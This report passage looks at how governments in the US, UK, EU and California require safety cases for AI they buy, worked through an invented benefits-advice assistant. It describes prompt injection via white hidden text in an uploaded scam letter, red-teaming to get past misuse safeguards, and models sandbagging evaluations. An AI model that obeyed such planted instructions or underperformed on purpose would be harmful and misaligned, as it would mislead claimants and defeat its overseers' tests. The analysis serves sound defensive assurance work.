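The government's right to test may be more useful than any of the documents. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. Zava adds that these tests can run on the system as deployed and configured for the government's users, and that the contractor must use its best efforts to provide the tools. The department could put its own 2,000 enquiries to the finished assistant, with the vendor's instructions and search tool in place. Zava would try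 out these tests during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how the real service behaves.

Somebody in the department still has to write the questions and mark the answers, and the criteria are loose. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and that people could read it very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, called the final clause a significant improvement but thought an administration could still interpret the accuracy terms to suit a political agenda. A vendor cannot soundly argue that its system meets a criterion the buyer may define later. A specific limit, such as "no more than one misleading answer about deadlines in every 1,000", would be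 much easier to check, though harder to promise.

### British defence requires an argument

The Ministry of Defence adds AI to its existing safety rules. Its main internal AI policy, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to every defence project that includes AI. Project teams must analyse the hazards that AI introduces and report any new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. They must also include AI's safety risks in the relevant safety cases, along with security risks such as an enemy tampering with training data.

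Suppose the integrator that built the benefits assistant also offered the Royal Air Force an assistant to help mechanics find maintenance instructions. If the assistant gave the wrong torque for a bolt, an aircraft could crash. Under JSP 936, the integrator would have to show that it had the people, processes and experience for safety-related work, and produce evidence to support confidence in the safety argument.

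The safety case would also have to address the fact that another company trained the model. The Ministry of Defence accepts that most suppliers use commercial software and data, and that it cannot assure these as thoroughly as custom-built products. Such suppliers must develop "compelling arguments" for why the third-party components have not undermined confidence in the result. The integrator might argue that the assistant shows mechanics the original page of the manual and never a figure generated by the model, and present tests of that restriction.

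The integrator would find other duties harder to meet. The team must document the provenance of all data used to train and test the AI, including data from third parties. Anthropic's system card describes its training data only as a proprietary mix of broad categories, so an integrator that rents Anthropic's model would have little to submit. If the forces will use a system in a different environment from the one it was tested in, the team must analyse and mitigate the differences. That rule would stop the integrator from presenting a general test of factual knowledge as evidence of performance in a hangar.

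The ministry softens these requirements considerably in its cover note. It calls the publication in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development, and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. A supplier with no record of its model's training data may therefore find the rule negotiable. A firmer limit elsewhere in the document bars the ministry from adopting AI that is too complex or unpredictable to assure at a tolerable risk. The policy also permits a marginal claim, an argument that the AI is no riskier than the equipment or human decision it replaces.

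The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), revised in September, gives ownership of the safety case to the senior responsible owner, who is the official accountable for the programme, or to the user. Someone independent assures the case, and industry gives "relevant support". If the benefits department worked this way, its official would have to combine the vendor's submission with what her own staff knew about claimants and advisers, and then sign the resulting case.

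Not every purchase needs a safety case. The owner should consider whether a simple risk assessment would do, and whether a case should stand alone or form part of the case for a larger system. The RAF's maintenance assistant would probably belong in the case for the aircraft. When the Ministry of Defence buys a managed service, the case should cover the whole service, which helps with AI that a vendor runs on its own computers. The ministry wants work on the case to begin as early as possible, so that planning the argument can influence which supplier it chooses and whether it buys off the shelf. The owner then has to keep the case up to date, with reviews at least every two years. England's health service also requires safety cases for health software, but divides the work differently between manufacturer and user.

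Britain's Ministry of Defence still uses cards as a supplement. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry's guide for industry warns that model cards alone will not give enough visibility of AI risks or of the system around the model, and recommends data cards and system cards too. By "system card", the guide means a structured record of a deployed system, its environment and its risks. Defence organisations use this record as a "single source of truth", a role that a developer's system card could not fill.

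### Why AI risk is hard to put a number on

Safety cases for military aviation are among the most demanding in government. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice to the organisations it regulates, says that AI may bring safety risks that are "difficult to quantify in the overarching System Safety Case". It attributes this difficulty to detailed requirements and how engineers verify them.

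In conventional software, engineers break down the requirements for the whole system into requirements for the program, then into detailed requirements that programmers turn into code. A reviewer can trace a requirement such as "warn the pilot below 500 feet" to the lines that trigger the warning, and trace any line back to the reason for it. With machine learning, this chain often breaks at the detailed level, as the Ministry of Defence explains in JSP 936. A language model, for example, has no line of code that prevents it from quoting last year's deadline. Its behaviour comes from training, so engineers have to infer from tests whether the model will keep behaving as required.

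When an AI component's failure rate is uncertain, so is the accident rate estimated in the safety case. In an invented example, an accident happens only if two independent safeguards fail on the same flight. If each fails once in 1,000 flights, the accident should happen about once in a million flights. If one safeguard is replaced with an AI component whose failure rate could be anywhere between one in 100 and one in 10,000, the estimate ranges from one accident in 100,000 flights to one in 10 million. An authority that tolerates one in a million cannot tell whether the system meets its limit. If the AI tends to fail in the same bad weather as the other safeguard, multiplying the two rates gives the wrong estimate even if both rates are known.

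More testing reduces uncertainty about an AI component's risks but does not remove it. The Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test an AI component in all foreseeable conditions, and regards testing as no substitute for sound development. It still wants the safety case to include the risks and the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify them, and it wants operators to keep looking for evidence that the system is unsafe once it is in service. It also recommends designs that rely less on the AI. Engineers can freeze the model before use so that it stops learning, limit its behaviour with a monitor built by traditional methods, and provide manual overrides.

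The notice is guidance for systems that affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, though the authority thinks its principles may be useful for administrative software. They would be useful for the benefits assistant, where the vendor could add an ordinary program that checks every date in an answer against the department's table of deadlines and blocks any date not in it. A reviewer could inspect that program line by line, and the claim about deadlines would no longer rest on the model's reliability alone. The program would not catch a date that is in the table but belongs to the wrong rule, so the claimant whose partner had just moved in would still need another safeguard.

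### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a product law that applies to private and public buyers alike. The provider of a "high-risk" system must draw up technical documentation before putting it on the market. This must cover the system's purpose and design, its training data, signed and dated test reports, human oversight arrangements, the risk management process and a plan for monitoring after sale. As part of risk management, the provider must judge whether the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable. That judgement belongs in a safety case too, but the Act organises the documentation under headings and does not require a single argument linking the evidence to a claim.

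AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits counts as high-risk. An assistant that only quotes guidance about deadlines probably doesn't count, but the same software would if the department used it to help decide whose payments to stop. For most such high-risk uses, the provider itself checks that the system meets the requirements, and regulators can demand the documentation. A public body deploying such a system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use.

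The Act as adopted applies these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions. A contracting authority should therefore confirm the date in the current consolidated text before it writes the duties into a tender.

Developers of general-purpose models, the kind an integrator rents, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, which the Act empowers the Commission to enforce with fines from 2 August 2026. They must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. An integrator selling in Europe therefore has a legal basis for requesting information that its American counterpart may have to negotiate for.

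The document closest in form to a safety case is the model report in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models explain to the EU's AI Office why each model's "systemic" risks are acceptable, what safety margins they have allowed and what conditions would invalidate the justification. A vendor could usefully list such conditions in its own safety case, for example by stating that the case fails if the department's guidance pages go out of date. But the model report covers dangers such as help with weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control, and it goes to the regulator. A benefits department might see only a published summary, which would not mention deadlines.

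California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new one. The report can be part of a system card. The law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of that risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives buyers some reason to trust what they read. However, no official has to approve the report before release, and developers need not prove that the remaining risk is acceptable.

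### The regimes compared

An integrator selling the same assistant in several places could face quite different demands. In the table, "argument" means someone must explain why the evidence makes the risk acceptable.

| Regime | Document | Argument or information? | Author | Reviewer | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Acceptable use policy, cards, user resources and a feedback channel | Information, about truthfulness and neutrality | Mostly the developer; the vendor submits it | The agency buying the model | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
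| US memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22, high-impact uses | Impact assessment and test results | Mostly information, with a signed acceptance of risk | The deploying agency, with the vendor's help | An independent reviewer inside the agency | The agency stops using the system, unless it grants a waiver |
| GSA clause | Configuration guidance, test methods, agents' activity records and subcontractors' attestations | Information | The contractor | The contracting officer; the government may run its own tests | Suspension or termination |
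| UK defence, JSP 936 and JSP 815 | Safety case that includes AI risks | Argument | The senior responsible owner or user, with the supplier's evidence | Independent assurers | The ministry must not adopt AI whose assurance presents too much risk |
| UK military aviation | Air system safety case | Argument, including the uncertainty in risk estimates | The operator, with evidence from the designer | The Military Aviation Authority, which agrees the approach to assuring AI in certified aircraft | The authority can withhold its agreement |
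| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Mostly information, with a judgement on remaining risk | The provider | Usually the provider itself; regulators on request | Fines and removal from the market |
| EU Code of Practice | Model report | Argument, about systemic risks only | The developer | The EU's AI Office | Loss of the code as a way to show compliance; fines if the developer breaches the Act |
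| California SB 53 | Transparency report and, for large developers, a risk framework | Mostly information | The developer | Nobody before release; the attorney general enforces the law | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

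## Defining the system, its use and the acceptable risk

Anyone who writes or requests a safety case has to begin with the top claim, the statement that the rest of the case supports. A vendor's first attempt for the benefits assistant might read "the model is safe". No test result could contradict this claim, because the vendor has not specified the software, its intended use or how many mistakes would make it unsafe.

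### A claim that a test could disprove

A usable claim is much longer:

> Between 1 April and 30 September 2027, release 3.2 of the benefits assistant will give misleading answers to no more than one in 1,000 questions about claim deadlines that members of the public type in English on the department's website. This holds while the assistant can search only the department's current guidance, cannot open or change anyone's records, and passes a question to a human adviser during office hours whenever it cannot match the question to the guidance.

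These details define the operating context. "Release 3.2" has to mean the whole configuration: the rented model and its version, the vendor's instructions and the search tool. Questions in Polish fall outside the claim until somebody tests them. The restriction on tools matters because a wrong answer would become a wrong entry in someone's file if the vendor later connected the assistant to the claims database. The department must review the claim by the end date. The wording also leaves a gap because many people fill in forms at night, when no adviser is on duty. The vendor must either explain what the assistant does then or switch it off.

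"Misleading" also needs a definition. The department could count an answer as misleading if following it would cause a person to claim late or not at all, given her real circumstances. This would include an answer that accurately quoted a rule that did not apply to the claimant whose partner had just moved in, which would pass if "misleading" meant only misquoting the guidance.

The maximum error rate in the claim determines how much testing the vendor has to do. If benefits officers marked 2,000 randomly chosen deadline answers and found none misleading, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of misleading answers was below about 1.5 in 1,000. They would need about 3,000 answers, none of them misleading, to support a limit of one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support one in 10,000. A department that wants a very strict limit should expect to pay for a lot of marking, or ask for safeguards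 that an engineer can inspect.

### Types of claim

The example combines a numerical limit with several conditions, but a vendor could frame the claim in other ways. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims into types. The paper draws on a review of 112 studies, and most of the team work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The table applies the paper's main types to the assistant.

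| Type of claim | Wording for the benefits assistant | What the vendor has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | It misleads people on no more than one deadline question in 1,000 | The actual rate, and why that limit is acceptable |
| Marginal | It misleads people no more often than the department's telephone advisers do | Both rates on comparable questions, and why the advisers are a fair standard |
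| Constrained | It is safe for questions in English about three named benefits | That something keeps other questions out |
| Envelope-constrained | It is safe while it can find a matching passage, and otherwise hands over to an adviser | That it notices when it has no match, and that the handover works |
| Capability-limited | It cannot open, change or stop anyone's claim | That the restriction holds when someone tries to get round it |

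The official most wants to know roughly how many claimants the assistant will mislead, and an absolute limit gives her that figure. To use one, she needs correct answers to check the assistant's answers against. Benefits rules supply them for most deadline questions, but many government tasks have no agreed right answer. For those, Lee and colleagues recommend a marginal claim. In their case study of a tool for scoring tenders, the claim is that a human and an AI together do no worse than two human reviewers.

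The argument for marginal claims is that a department always has an existing service, which also makes mistakes. If telephone advisers mislead one caller in 200, rejecting an assistant that misleads one in 500 leaves claimants worse off. But someone must first measure how often the advisers mislead callers. Lee and colleagues found that studies making such claims often did not check whether the baseline had been shown to be safe, or did not define how much worse a system could be and still count as "no worse".

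The same error rate can also cause different amounts of harm. If the telephone line takes 50,000 deadline questions a year and the website takes 200,000, the website misleads four times as many people at the same rate, although some of them would otherwise have had no advice. Advisers make scattered mistakes, whereas one outdated page can mislead everybody who asks about the same benefit that week. If the vendor compares each release only with the one before, and may let the error rate rise by 10% each time, the rate could be more than two and a half times as high after ten updates.

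Conditional claims are the most common kind in the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed. They suit language models, which people can use for almost anything, because the conditions limit the claim to what somebody has tested. But a vendor can keep adding conditions until it has promised nothing. For example, "safe provided that users check every answer against the guidance" would be useless to claimants who came to the assistant because they could not follow the guidance. The department should ask who or what enforces each condition.

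Some conditions are easier to enforce than others. If the assistant has no password for the claims database, an engineer can confirm in an afternoon that it cannot change a record. If it has the password and the vendor relies on the model's training to prevent changes, the department needs evidence from people who have tried hard to make it misbehave. Lee and colleagues call the first a control-based limit and the second an intrinsic one. They allow a case to combine several types of claim, and the department would benefit from doing so. It could set an absolute limit for deadline answers, make the limit conditional on restrictions that it can check, and use the advisers' record to judge whether the limit is sensible.

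### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a risk is within a set limit, British safety law requires whoever creates it to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually speak of a risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when an unsupported stretch of roadway collapsed. The court told employers to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if it can prove that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

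The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. It regards a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

The legal duty concerns health and safety rather than late benefit claims, but the department could use the same method. Suppose claimants ask 200,000 deadline questions a year and the assistant just meets its limit, giving 200 misleading answers. The department estimates that each misleading answer costs the claimant £500 on average, because most people discover the mistake in time and a few lose months of rent. The total harm is £100,000 a year.

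For £20,000 a year, the vendor could add the date-checking program described earlier. If it stopped 120 of the 200 misleading answers, it would save claimants £60,000. Under ALARP the department should buy it, even though the assistant already meets the limit. The department could also pay advisers to read every deadline answer before the claimant sees it. At £2 an answer, this would cost £400,000 a year and prevent at most £40,000 of remaining harm. The department could fairly call that grossly disproportionate, though the law sets no exact ratio.

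A critic would object that the £500 average hides severe losses, such as a family losing its home, and that the same sum hurts a poor claimant more than a comfortable one. The department can partly meet this objection by giving more weight to severe losses, but it still has to make a judgement about them. ALARP also makes bidding harder, because bidders can price a fixed limit but cannot know which extra precautions the buyer will want. The tender could ask each bidder to price a few optional safeguards separately.

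### Who should set the limit

A vendor has good reasons to want a say in setting the acceptable error rate. It knows what rate is achievable, and a department that demands perfection will get no honest bids. But a vendor that chooses its own limit can make almost any safety case succeed.

Lee and colleagues illustrate statistical reasoning with an organisation that estimates a system's risk score at 0.18 and considers the system acceptable because its own approved threshold is 0.25. Had the score been 0.30, the organisation could have approved a threshold of 0.35 and justified the system in the same way. Lee and colleagues do not explain in the illustration why 0.25 is tolerable or what that score would mean for the people affected. Elsewhere in the framework, they require a justification for each threshold and a record of how it was selected.

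The benefits vendor could do the same thing less obviously. Say it tests 2,000 deadline questions and finds 14 misleading answers, a rate of seven in 1,000. The department's limit is one in 1,000, so the assistant fails. If the vendor instead promises "at least 99% accuracy", the assistant passes, although seven in 1,000 would still mean 1,400 misleading answers a year. Or the vendor could keep the department's limit and change what it counts. If it adds 18,000 easy questions about opening hours and gets them all right, the rate falls to 0.7 in 1,000 and the assistant passes with no error in the arithmetic. The tender therefore has to specify the kind of question tested and the definition of a mistake, as well as the limit.

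A company can also argue that its system follows the company's own safety framework, and that no system following that framework could pose an unacceptable risk. The company needs separate evidence for the second claim.

The department is a better choice than the vendor to set the acceptable risk because it is accountable for the harm. But it is not neutral, since it may want the assistant because it plans to close the telephone line, and the claimants who bear the risk have no say in the decision. An outside regulator could apply the same standard to every department and resist pressure to save money, but it would know less about each service, and probably no regulator has that job for a benefits website assistant.

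British workplace safety regulation is a reasonable model. An outside authority sets the boundaries and the test, and the organisation that creates the risk argues that it has met them. For the assistant, a central government body could set the highest error rate any department may accept for advice about people's income. The department would then set its own, stricter limit after talking to claimants' groups, and publish it in the tender before seeing any vendor's test results. Bidders could argue that the limit was unrealistic, but they would have to do so openly and before they knew who had won.

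### From a model to the product built on it

Even a scrupulous developer's safety case for its model cannot replace this work, because the vendor's instructions and search tool can change the results. Lee and colleagues point out that the way people work with the system can change them too. An accurate model can mislead claimants by quoting an outdated page. A product could also be fairly safe even if its model often gets dates wrong, provided another program checks every date.

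*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025), proposes a way to join the two levels. It observes that researchers working on the most capable models mostly study whether a model has dangerous abilities, apart from any particular setting. It also argues that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm by itself, because somebody with a motive and resources has to use what it produces. This argument is less convincing for AI agents that act with little supervision, but it fits the benefits assistant well, because a wrong date causes harm only when a claimant relies on it.

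BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It divides the whole case into four connected arguments:

- **Ethics.** The department explains how it has traded safety against other values, and why the people affected or their representatives should accept the result. Sending every question in Polish to an adviser would reduce errors, but Polish speakers would wait longer for help.
- **System safety.** The vendor and the department identify what could go wrong in the service as a whole and show that the controls work, including the date-checking program and the human advisers.
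- **Models trained for one purpose.** If the vendor has trained a small model to recognise deadline questions, it justifies the training data and the accuracy it requires.
- **The general-purpose model.** The vendor uses the developer's tests and outside reviews to support claims about the rented model's abilities and safeguards.

The developer's system card belongs under the last of these. The BIG argument's main contribution is to connect the parts. Habli and colleagues illustrate the connections with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors identify a clinical danger, such as recommending a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers then train the model with a penalty for that recommendation, and the safety case links the penalty to the danger it is meant to prevent. The benefits vendor could likewise link the assistant's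 question about household changes to the advisers' experience of claimants who forget to mention a new partner.

The York team also warn that human oversight can fail for social reasons, for example if staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI. A claim that relies on advisers to catch mistakes therefore needs evidence about them, such as whether they have time to overrule the assistant and whether their managers support them when they do.

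### Contracts for any lawful use

All this assumes the buyer is willing to state what the system is for. In early 2026, parts of the US government wanted contracts that left the use open.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to summarise the best-known dispute, between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days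 later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

GSA released its first draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on the same day as that order. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", but would not have required anyone to retrain the model. The law firm Burr & Forman connected the licence to the Anthropic dispute in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

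No vendor could write a safety case for everything such a licence allowed. The benefits department might lawfully give the assistant to its fraud team to help decide whose payments to stop, a use that nobody had tested. The rule against refusals could also have weakened the safety case for the original use. The claim about deadlines depends on the assistant declining to answer when it finds no matching passage, and a contracting officer could have argued that this was one of the vendor's discretionary policies. But GSA let the parties revise the licence for an individual order, so a department that wanted limits could have negotiated them.

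The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's limits on the use of its AI created unacceptable operational uncertainty (Mills, 2026, *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use*). Commanders have an obvious interest in knowing before an emergency whether a company's terms rule out a lawful order. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, that elected governments rather than software companies should decide what the armed forces may do.

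Anthropic's court case concerns the government's response to its refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition, in which the company argues that the ruling against it gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that he did not give it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

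Safety engineering offers a separate reason for limits. Without evidence that a model can reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, there is no safety case for letting it choose targets, even if the law permits it. But this does not give the developer a veto, because the Pentagon could run its own tests, write its own safety case for the new use and have a responsible official accept the risk, much as British defence rules expect. A contract could then allow any lawful use, as long as no new use began before someone had made a safety case for it. That would not satisfy a company that objects to mass surveillance on principle, because even a reliable surveillance system can be morally wrong.

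The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and related measures. She found the designation to be unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case, under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably do so, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's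 favour in three major cases since 2018.

GSA backed down sooner. Pullin and colleagues explain that its June draft dropped the open-ended licence and the rule against refusals, and limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. With similar wording, the benefits department could list the same uses in its contract and in the top claim. Giving the assistant to the fraud team would then require a contract change as well as a new safety case.

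## Building the argument and evidence for a language model

Once the department has settled the top claim and the acceptable risk, the vendor can build the rest of the case. With the department's help, it lists the ways the assistant could harm people and chooses an argument for how the system deals with each. It then finds evidence for those arguments and records its assumptions and the remaining risk. A vendor that starts from its existing test results will tend to argue about whatever those tests measured.

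### Hazards and the hazard log

Feakins and colleagues take their terms from an international standard. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For example, an out-of-date guidance page is a hazard, and it is a hazardous event if the assistant quotes last year's deadline from that page to a claimant. The risk depends on how many claimants this happens to and how much rent they lose.

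Engineers usually look for hazards as a group, working through each part of the system to ask how it could fail and what would follow. For the assistant, the group should include benefits officers and telephone advisers, who know what claimants tend to misunderstand. But this method relies on engineers understanding how each part behaves. Lee and colleagues point out that some weaknesses of language models, such as giving in to a user who asks the model to play a role, appear only in tests that resemble real use. The group therefore has to keep adding hazards as testers find them.

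It records them in a hazard log, a maintained list of each hazard's severity, likelihood, controls and owner. Suppose the department asks for a new release that also lets claimants upload a letter and ask what it means. Three invented entries for that release might look like this.

| | Wrong advice | Disclosure of personal data | Instructions hidden in an uploaded document |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could happen | A claimant gets the wrong deadline and claims late | The assistant shows one claimant details from another's letter | A scam letter contains white text on a white background, which makes the assistant give out a fraudster's phone number as the department's |
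| Severity | Usually small, but some people lose months of rent | Very high for someone hiding from a violent partner | High, because the caller may hand over bank details |
| Likelihood before new controls | About 200 cases a year | Unknown; none in the trial | Low until a fraudster finds wording that works, then high |
| Controls | Quoting only from current guidance; a program that checks dates; handover to advisers | No link to the claims database; separate storage for each conversation; deletion of letters afterwards | A program that blocks any phone number, web link or bank account not on the department's list |
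| Owner | The department's head of guidance | The vendor's head of security | The department's head of fraud prevention |
| Main argument | It does no worse than the telephone advisers and stays within the limit | It cannot reach other people's data | The safeguards hold against determined attackers |
| Remaining risk | About 80 cases a year | A claimant leaves a conversation open on a library computer | The letter persuades the assistant to call the scam genuine, without giving a number |

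Feakins and colleagues also describe the order in which to choose controls. A team first tries to eliminate the hazard, then to make the harm less likely or less severe, and the risk's owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The department could eliminate the danger from hidden instructions by refusing all uploads. If it decides to allow them because people with confusing letters badly need the help, the log should record why.

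### Arguing that the system lacks the ability

The three hazards need different arguments. Lee and colleagues sort safety arguments into demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative types, and expect real cases to mix them. The simplest argument is that a system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out this "inability" argument in detail for cyberattacks. The template came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the AI Security Institute.

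The developer begins by describing ways its model could help an attacker, naming the attacker, method and target in each. In one, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

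Nobody can test the model on a real power station, so the developer chooses substitute tasks. The template uses "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. These puzzles are easy to mark, but the developer has to show that success at them predicts success at real attacks. The developer also needs a pass mark, which in the template is that the model must not raise a non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. Someone therefore has to measure how well non-experts and apprentices perform without the model.

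The developer then runs the tests and argues that the results show the best the model can do. A capable model can look harmless if the testers write poor instructions or don't give it the right tools. It could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

Each step of the argument comes with a list of defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. For example, a developer under commercial pressure might pick tasks that its model does badly on, and outside review of the tasks helps with this. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer's list would omit them. A hostile state could also have better material for training the model than the testers had, and a cautious pass mark helps with that.

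Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that tests of ability were enough to rule out certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models were too weak to pose them. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models overall for cyber tasks. A reassuring result from an older model would be poor evidence about these two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends that the safety case for a model with a dangerous ability rest instead on the measures that prevent people from misusing it.

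The benefits vendor cannot use an inability argument for wrong advice, because any language model can give a wrong date. For personal data, it can make a stronger inability argument than the cyber template allows. The assistant has no connection to the claims database, so it could not disclose a stranger's record from it, however capable the model was. This argument does not cover letters that claimants upload, because the assistant has to read them. The vendor therefore needs separate evidence that the assistant cannot access files from one conversation during another.

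### Arguing that safeguards stop misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that sells access to an AI assistant capable of helping a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse requests for such help. It also filters questions and answers, checks customers' identities, bans offenders and pays people who report weaknesses.

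The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. A red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how long each member takes. When the developer catches a member, it adds the delay a ban would have caused to their time instead of banning them, which would slow the test down. It estimates that delay with a separate team that tries to open new accounts.

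The developer then converts hours into risk with a formula:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) by making attackers spend time getting around them. If 40 days with an unprotected assistant would give a novice a 10% chance, and getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches 10% only after 100 days, when many people would have given up.

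Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and each success does £1 billion of damage. If 0.1% of attempts succeed without the assistant, the expected damage is £20 million a year. It rises to £100 million if 0.5% succeed with an unprotected assistant, but only to £30 million if 0.15% succeed with the safeguards on. With safeguards, the assistant therefore adds £10 million a year, which the developer compares with the limit it has set.

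Safeguards can weaken after release, when far more people are looking for flaws in them. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep testing them, and have the developer commit to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of a warning. They tested that deadline in a simulation where someone suddenly finds a way past every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices needed time to use the discovery.

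Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience, and a developer keen to release its product could choose experts likely to give favourable estimates. The red-teaming results also depend on how good the red team is. The AI Security Institute would count a failed attack as evidence only if the attackers were capable and had good reason to try. In the example case, the developer pays its red team large sums for success and excludes anyone with a stake in the company.

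The approach also fails when an attacker needs only a few requests or can do harm quickly, and both are true of the scam letter. The vendor could pay testers to write letters that make the assistant pass on a false phone number, and record how long this takes them. But a fraudster who finds one letter that works can post it to 50,000 people the same week, so a month's delay would be far too long. The program that blocks unknown phone numbers is better protection because it works even when the assistant tries to pass on a false one.

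Developers of more autonomous systems may also argue that they do not need to trust a model, because people and other software supervise it closely enough to catch harmful actions in time.

### Comparators and standards

To assess the risk of wrong advice, the vendor can compare the assistant's answers with those of the telephone advisers. The officers who mark the answers should not know which came from the assistant.

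This argument may need much less testing than one for a strict limit. If the department knew that advisers misled one caller in 200, or 0.5%, then 1,000 assistant answers without a misleading one would be good evidence that the assistant was better. But the department may have only an estimate. If it found five misleading answers in a sample of 1,000 calls, the advisers' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, and the comparison would be much weaker. Comparing the assistant with advisers also doesn't help with hidden instructions, because a human reader would never see the white text.

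In an argument from conformity, the vendor claims that a system is safe because it meets a standard. The vendor has to show that the standard addresses the hazard, that the assistant meets the standard, and that systems meeting it are safe enough. An auditor's certificate supports only the second of these claims.

Carmakers can draw on ISO 26262, an international standard that sets safety levels for vehicle systems. Feakins and colleagues say the most advanced AI models have no established equivalent, though people are working on standards. The benefits vendor could reasonably cite a recognised security standard for how it stores uploaded letters, because engineers have long experience of how stored data leaks. But a certificate for ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, would do little to show that the assistant gives the right deadline.

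### Kinds of evidence

Lee and colleagues group evidence into seven families. The examples and weaknesses below apply them to the assistant.

| Family | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Officers' marks for answers to past enquiries | The sample may lack some kinds of question |
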